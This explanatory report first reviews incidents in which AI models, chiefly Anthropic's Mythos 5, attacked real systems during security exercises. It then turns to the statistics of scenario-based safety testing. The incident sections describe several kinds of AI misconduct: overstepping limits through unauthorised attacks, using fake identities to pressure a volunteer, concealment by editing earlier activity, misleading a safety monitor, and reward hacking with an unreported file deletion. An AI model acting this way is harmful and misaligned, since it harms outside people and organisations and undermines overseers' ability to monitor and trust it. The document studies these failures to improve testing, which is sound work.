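In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It revised this view in September, saying that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now identifies two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harming others to finish a task.

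Anthropic found no attempt in the four incidents to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. The evidence on Mythos 5's honesty is less clear. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity also found weak signs of unexpressed doubts. These results could reflect self-deception, concealment or the limits of the methods, and Anthropic does not treat them as decisive.

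Biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a Claude model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning had convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

### Was it just a misconfiguration?

Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, supports the simpler explanation. It attributes the incidents to internet access that should not have been available and a fictional company name that, through human error, matched a real domain. It reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and argues that they reveal nothing notable about any particular model.

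Models from other companies made similar mistakes in Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, which had also been told they had no internet access, had broken into a real website. Google confirmed three incidents from May involving Gemini (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real.

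Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But the misconfiguration explains only how the models reached real systems, not why they attacked those systems. When Anthropic gave different models the transcript up to Mythos 5's decision to publish, Mythos 5 held back on its next turn only about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always did. Under identical circumstances, the choice of model made a large difference. This doesn't show that Opus 5 is safe in general, since it almost never held back at a similar point in the research model's transcript.

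A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is further evidence that misconfigured internet access is not the whole explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore applies only to its own four incidents.

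Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5, which carried out 43 runs in total. That rate of 21% is far above Irregular's one in 10,000, though the two figures cover different models and exercises. AISI made configuration errors too, and in some runs they led the model to think the task had no permitted solution. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

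### When the premise is false

A scenario normally includes facts that the system can rely on. In these tests, the models were given one that was wrong, and they needed to reject it when the evidence contradicted it. Similarly, a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus when a remote worker it was supposed to trust wrongly told it that there was no active bus.

Anthropic had already tested models on security exercises and on other kinds of reckless behaviour, but it acknowledges that it had never tested a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its limits. The developer's own account is unusually direct evidence of a gap in its tests. But the failures happened during testing with the usual filters off, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour.

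It is hard to write a scenario that tests whether a model will mistake a real system for a simulation, because in any simulated version the model would be right to call it one. In Anthropic's new version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation as Mythos 5 did.

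According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they recognise a test. Replaying the original transcripts helps a little to settle this, because they contain evidence from the real internet, but any further responses from the outside world still have to be simulated.

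### Does practice in simulations teach models to assume one?

Models do much of their training in simulated environments, so they may learn that an unfamiliar system is probably fake. Realistic simulations could strengthen this habit by teaching them that realistic details prove little. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and then finds five independent signs of reality. If each sign is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds become

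$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3^5 = \frac{243}{99},$$

or a 71% chance that the internet is real. If the model has seen such convincing simulations that each sign is only 1.2 times as likely on the real internet, the chance is still under 3%. The figures are invented, but they show how experience with good simulations could make a model slow to notice that it has left one.

Anthropic found some evidence for this. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that it was in a simulation. In one, it paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that the environment was "a sandbox anyway". These episodes were concentrated in a subset of computer tasks, some of which had flaws that ruled out the intended solution. The websites in these tasks were fake, so training gave the model no reason to doubt that it was in a simulation.

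Other evidence makes it less likely that the habit of treating environments as simulated was the main cause. This kind of reasoning became less common as Mythos 5's training progressed. It was slightly more common late in Opus 5's training than late in Mythos 5's, yet Opus 5 did less harm in the new exercise. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, and the early Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated. Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence that its environment was real when it saw each piece alone, so it had not learned to treat everything as fake. Its instructions had also told it that it had no internet access, which could explain its initial assumption without any habit from training.

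There is somewhat better evidence for a different gap in the training. Anthropic had prepared tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause.

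### The remedies

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers must verify that the environment is isolated, confirm that the task has a solution, monitor each run as it happens and state which systems the model may attack. Anthropic now wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access", because a claim becomes false if the isolation fails but an instruction still applies.

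Better wording may not be enough during a long test. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits just before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. An instruction at the start might work better, because the model would not yet have committed to an attack. But the result suggests developers can't rely on one over thousands of actions.

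Anthropic has therefore added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It has also added impossible security exercises to its pre-release tests. AISI is introducing live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Irregular plans to recheck fictional company names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time.

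## Estimating how much a scenario set has missed

Developers usually add scenarios after a failure has exposed a gap. They cannot list the gaps that remain, but with a random sample of real use they can estimate how often the system will encounter something outside its scenario set and put an upper limit on how often it fails.

### Failure per scenario

Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario as the chance that a system fails in one scenario drawn at random from real use. If $w_i$ is the share of real use that consists of scenarios of kind $i$ (the operational profile), and the system fails in a fraction $\theta_i$ of them, the overall probability is

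$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

Here is an invented example, in which a developer has tested every kind of scenario on its list:

| | Share of real use | Chance of failure | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds on the list | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000099 |
| Kinds not on the list | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |

The total is about 1 in 10,000. If the developer fixed every remaining fault on the list, the total would fall by only 1%, because the rest comes from kinds of fault that are not on the list.

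The developer would get the same test results whether the system failed in one in a million of the unlisted scenarios or in all of them. The overall failure rate would be one in a million in the first case and about one in a hundred in the second. Testing every listed scenario therefore gives no useful upper limit on the risk. To set one, the developer needs to know what share of real use is unlisted, because the overall failure rate can't exceed the failure rate on the list plus that share.

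Something like this 1% can arise from a deliberate choice. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires cars to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes a method that treats as foreseeable 99% of the observed range of behaviour, such as how closely other cars cut in. The remaining 1% presumably includes the most abrupt cut-ins, where a car is most likely to fail.

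The profile is hard to measure. Researchers estimate it from recorded driving, and one data set the review mentions contains 6,000 km. A situation that arises once every 100,000 km has about a 6% chance of appearing in that much driving. The profile also changes over time, for instance when a city digs up its roads.

### Faults found and risk removed

Zhao and colleagues use the same formula to compare authored scenarios with ordinary driving as ways to make a car safer by finding and fixing faults. They conclude that neither is always better. If a fault is equally likely to show up in every kind of scenario, authored tests do better only if they trigger it more often than ordinary driving does. If the fault affects only one kind of scenario, which method is better depends on how common that kind is.

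Consider a car with two faults, each of which causes a failure in 1% of the scenarios of one kind. The first kind makes up 0.01% of real driving and the second makes up 10%. The developer can afford 10,000 tests. It can draw them at random from real driving, or it can write 100 tests for each of 100 kinds, including these two. In this invented example, a fault that appears in a test gets fixed without creating another:

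| Method | Chance of finding the rarer fault | Chance of finding the commoner fault | Average failure probability left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random driving | 1% | Over 99.9% | About 1 in a million |
| Authored tests | 63% | 63% | About 1 in 2,700 |

The authored tests find more faults on average, but they leave the car about 350 times as likely to fail. The same problem arises with the "5,000-year bugs" in IBM's software. If the car had only the rarer fault, the authored tests would be the better choice.

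The comparison weights all failures equally, so a developer should repeat it for the most serious ones alone. It also assumes that the developer's list includes both kinds. If the first kind were missing, the authored tests would have no chance of finding its fault, while random driving would still have a 1% chance.

### How often something new turns up

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the share of future events that will be of a kind nobody has yet seen. It does not require knowing how many kinds exist. If a random sample contains $N$ events, and $n_1$ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

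$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

If engineers sort 2,000 events from real use into kinds and find 60 kinds that appear once, the estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%.

We can see why this works by checking, for each event in the sample, whether its kind appears among the other 1,999. For 60 events it does not, so 3% of the events would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. The next event will be compared with 2,000 events instead of 1,999, which makes little difference, so the chance that its kind will be new should also be about 3%.

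Other ways of judging whether a collection is complete are limited because nobody knows the total number of kinds. The 2025 review describes one that counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in recorded driving. The count should level off as the data grow, but nobody knows at what level, so engineers can't say what percentage they have reached. Good–Turing avoids this problem by estimating a share of events instead of a share of kinds. It therefore doesn't show how many kinds are missing, and the 3% could consist of five unseen kinds or five thousand.

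Waymo could have used the estimate in its review of 419 simulated collisions, 106 of which (25%) its scenario set did not cover. After adding scenarios for all 106, it could estimate the uncovered share of the next 419 by counting how many of the 106 were the only example of their kind and dividing by 419. If there were 30 (an invented figure), the share would be about 7%. The estimate would apply only to similar events, not to driving in general.

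The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds. It approaches 100% if they record the colour of every car, because nearly every event is then unique, and it is zero if they call everything "driving". A sensible rule is to separate two events only when the system might handle one correctly and the other wrongly, though engineers won't always know when that is. Even a well-chosen estimate does not measure how dangerous the new events will be.

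### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A developer may have a random sample in which the system never failed. If the true probability of failure is $\theta$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent draws is $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\theta \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 draws without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the system fails less than about 0.1% of the time. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

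By this rule, showing that a failure is rare takes a lot of evidence. Waymo's safety data imply that human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. A developer would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that a driverless car does better.

All those miles would also have to be driven with the same software, because the rule assumes a constant failure rate. An update creates a different system, so strictly the count goes back to zero. For instance, a clean record from before Waymo's August 2025 release would not have revealed the fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses.

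Few developers could restart their testing from scratch at every update. Zhao and colleagues discuss Bayesian methods, which combine test results with prior knowledge, such as good reason to think that a new version is no worse than the old one. A conservative form of the method uses only the prior knowledge the developer can support, then takes the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. This can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the argument that the update did no harm.

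An update also affects the Good–Turing estimate, though usually less, because other drivers mostly behave as before. But a car that brakes earlier or starts using freeways will meet different situations. The change can be larger for a language model, because people soon find new uses for a more capable one.

### Why authored scenarios can't replace random draws

Both methods give nonsense when applied to written scenarios. If a designer writes one scenario for each of 500 kinds, Good–Turing predicts that the next event is certain to be new. If the designer writes a second scenario for each kind, the predicted probability falls to zero, even though nothing about the road has changed.

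The rule of three fails in the same way. If a car passes 3,000 scenarios that a language model generated independently, the 0.1% limit applies to the next scenario from that model. It would apply to the next event on the road only if the model generated situations as often as they really occur. Waymo's collision scenarios don't meet that condition either.

Authored scenarios can still contribute to an estimate if the developer knows how common each kind is. If a car fails 20 of 1,000 representative tests of a cut-in that makes up one in 10,000 real scenarios (invented figures), that kind adds

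$$0.02 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.000002$$

to the overall failure probability. Such a calculation can't include the unlisted kinds, for which the developer knows neither number.

Simulation adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether a simulator and the road give similar failure rates. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83%, so the simulator does not qualify. The check is much weaker for rare failures, because 500 scenarios on the road would probably contain none, and a simulator that could never produce the failure would appear to match the road results perfectly.

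### Many runs of the same 25 situations

Many runs of the same test can look like a large sample. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models do on its tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

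Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times and has tested 20 models, which makes at least 2,500 runs, but the runs cover only 25 situations. If a model always cheated in 4% of all situations and never in the rest, and testers drew 25 situations at random, there would be a 36% chance that none of them triggered the cheating. The model would then score zero even if the testers ran each scenario a thousand times. There would be a 26% chance that two or more situations triggered it, giving a score of at least 8%.

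By the same reasoning, a model that never cheated in 25 randomly drawn situations might still cheat in up to 11% of all situations, at 95% confidence. Gray Swan's researchers wrote their scenarios instead of drawing them from real use, so even that limit doesn't apply to the tracker.

The tracker is better suited to comparing models, because they all face the same scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Small differences are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval that Faisal reports as 1.2% to 7.8%.

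One change to the situation can also alter the rate enormously. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If one agent in ten had a cheating neighbour (an invented figure), the overall rate would be

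$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 44\% = 6.2\%.$$

A test of agents without such neighbours would give a figure of 2%. Vaid's result also shows how the rule of three can mislead, since the rule assumes independent draws. When one agent's cheating leads others to cheat, 3,000 agents in the same network provide much less evidence than 3,000 working separately.

### What coverage measures count

Because failure probability is hard to estimate, engineers often measure coverage instead. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes several measures for collections of scenarios taken from recorded driving.

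The first uses tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". It checks whether every tag occurs in every category of scenario, such as a cut-in. With a set of tags $L$, a set of categories $C$ and a target of $n$ scenarios for each pairing,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|} \sum_{l \in L}\sum_{c \in C} \min(n, N_{l,c}),$$

where $N_{l,c}$ is the number of scenarios in category $c$ with tag $l$. If the target is ten, a pairing with seven scenarios counts as 0.7 and one with 50,000 counts as 1.

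Their other measures show how much of the recorded driving the scenarios capture. One is the share of moments that fall within at least one scenario, and another is the share of nearby road users who play a main part in a scenario. A fourth combines the two to show whether the scenarios include each road user for the whole time they are nearby.

de Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on drone recordings of over 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. They used 18 tags and ten categories, and found at least ten scenarios for all 180 pairings, which is 100% coverage for a target of ten. Yet the only road users in the data were cars and trucks. The tags also came in pairings with categories, so the score did not show whether larger combinations occurred.

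The scenarios covered only about 75% of the recorded moments. In the rest, no nearby vehicle fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that replacing all the categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would do the same, although those categories would not describe what the other vehicles did. False detections can also inflate the figure, because the measure counts a moment as covered even if the software has misidentified the scenario.

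According to the 2025 review, some researchers want a coverage measure to be a percentage that can realistically reach 100%. Such a measure helps developers decide when to stop testing, but it requires a fixed list of what to cover. Developers can reach 100% only because the measure excludes anything not on the list.

Coverage measures can still help a developer find and fill empty cells in a known table. de Gelder and colleagues also distinguish the operational design domain, the conditions a car is designed to operate in, from the conditions it actually encounters. They leave measuring the difference to future work. The floods that Waymo's cars drove into are an example of this difference.

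### Weighting crash types by frequency

One improvement is to give common crash types more weight. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system in which a language model turns a description of a crash type into a formal specification, and a program then edits the movements of vehicles in a traffic scene until the scene meets the specification. The result counts as valid only if independent checks find that the threat is real and that the car under test can avoid it.

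They started from the 37 types of event that the US road safety regulator uses to classify what happens just before a crash:

| Outcome | Types | Share of US crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the method, such as crashes with animals or involving a single vehicle | 14 | 28.7% |
| The public data or software lacked something necessary, such as traffic signals | 7 | 13.5% |
| Tried, but without a valid scenario | 5 | 10.9% |
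| At least one valid scenario | 11 | 46.9% |

The system reached 30% of the crash types, which account for 46.9% of all crashes. The weighted figure is more informative because it gives less credit for reaching rare types. But one valid scenario is enough for a type to count, so 46.9% is not the share of crashes that a car would avoid after passing the tests.

The weights also come from crashes between ordinary cars, so they reflect mistakes that human drivers make. A driverless car may rarely make those mistakes but may fail in situations that have little or no weight. The 37 types describe only what happens before a crash, but the Cruise robotaxi did some of its worst harm afterwards.

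Failure rates in generated scenarios depend heavily on how severe the designers make those scenarios. Zeng and colleagues tested Flow Planner, a program that learned to drive from data, in 64 scenes where the car ahead brakes. It failed in 13% of the scenes at the standard setting and in 42% when the designers specified harder braking. Neither figure estimates how often it would fail on the road, because the designers chose the severity.

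### Starting from real crashes

Scenarios based on past failures don't depend on anyone imagining the event. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) began with 2,295 crashes that companies had reported to the US regulator. They dropped those with a redacted description, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. This left 235, about a tenth of the original records.

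They sorted the crashes by type of road, movement of each vehicle and presence of roadworks. This gave 25 possible combinations, of which 14 occurred in the data. One combination, two vehicles going straight at an intersection without roadworks, made up 104 of the 235 crashes. To avoid testing mostly that combination, they divided the records into 20 clusters and had a language model write one scenario for each. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their intended combination. The simple driving program under test often hit traffic cones in these scenarios.

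The method starts from real events but loses some of their details. The language model rewrote each description to suit the simulator and invented one where the record contained no useful account. The largest loss came from excluding records that involved reversing vehicles or other movements the simulator could not easily reproduce. Unusual crashes are more likely to involve such movements, so this filter probably removed some of the records from which a developer would have learned most.

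Crash records also leave out the times nothing went wrong. Nine of the 235 crashes happened at roadworks, but nobody can calculate the probability of failure there without knowing how often driverless cars passed roadworks safely. The method assumes that future failures will resemble past ones, so it is a good way to avoid repeating a known failure, but it can't show how many unknown ones remain.

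### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

A single drive usually shows only whether the car crashed, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers can estimate its chance of giving a bad answer even if it has just given a good one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a study by researchers mainly at Anthropic, uses these chances to predict how a model will behave when far more people use it than took part in testing.

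The forecast focuses on the riskiest questions in a sample. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in 100 million ($10^{-8}$) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) chance. The exponent halves when the sample grows a hundredfold. If that pattern continued, the riskiest of a million questions would have a 1% ($10^{-2}$) chance. The researchers fit such curves using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

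The forecast uses much more information than the rule of three, because it takes account of how close the model came to giving a dangerous answer. A developer who asked each of the 10,000 questions once would probably see no dangerous answers, and could conclude from the rule only that the average rate was below about 0.03%.

The method relies on two strong assumptions. The sample must contain enough risky questions to show the pattern among the most extreme ones, and future questions must come from the same population as past ones. The study suggests building the sample from earlier use or a small trial release. Even then, a new feature can bring questions unlike any in the sample, and attackers deliberately look for such questions.

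As a partial remedy, the study proposes tracking the highest chance of a bad answer while people are using the model. The calculation would include new kinds of question as they arrived, and a developer could restrict the model before the risk grew too large. But the developer would still have to specify what kind of bad answer to look for, and OpenAI had not done this for flattery in April 2025.
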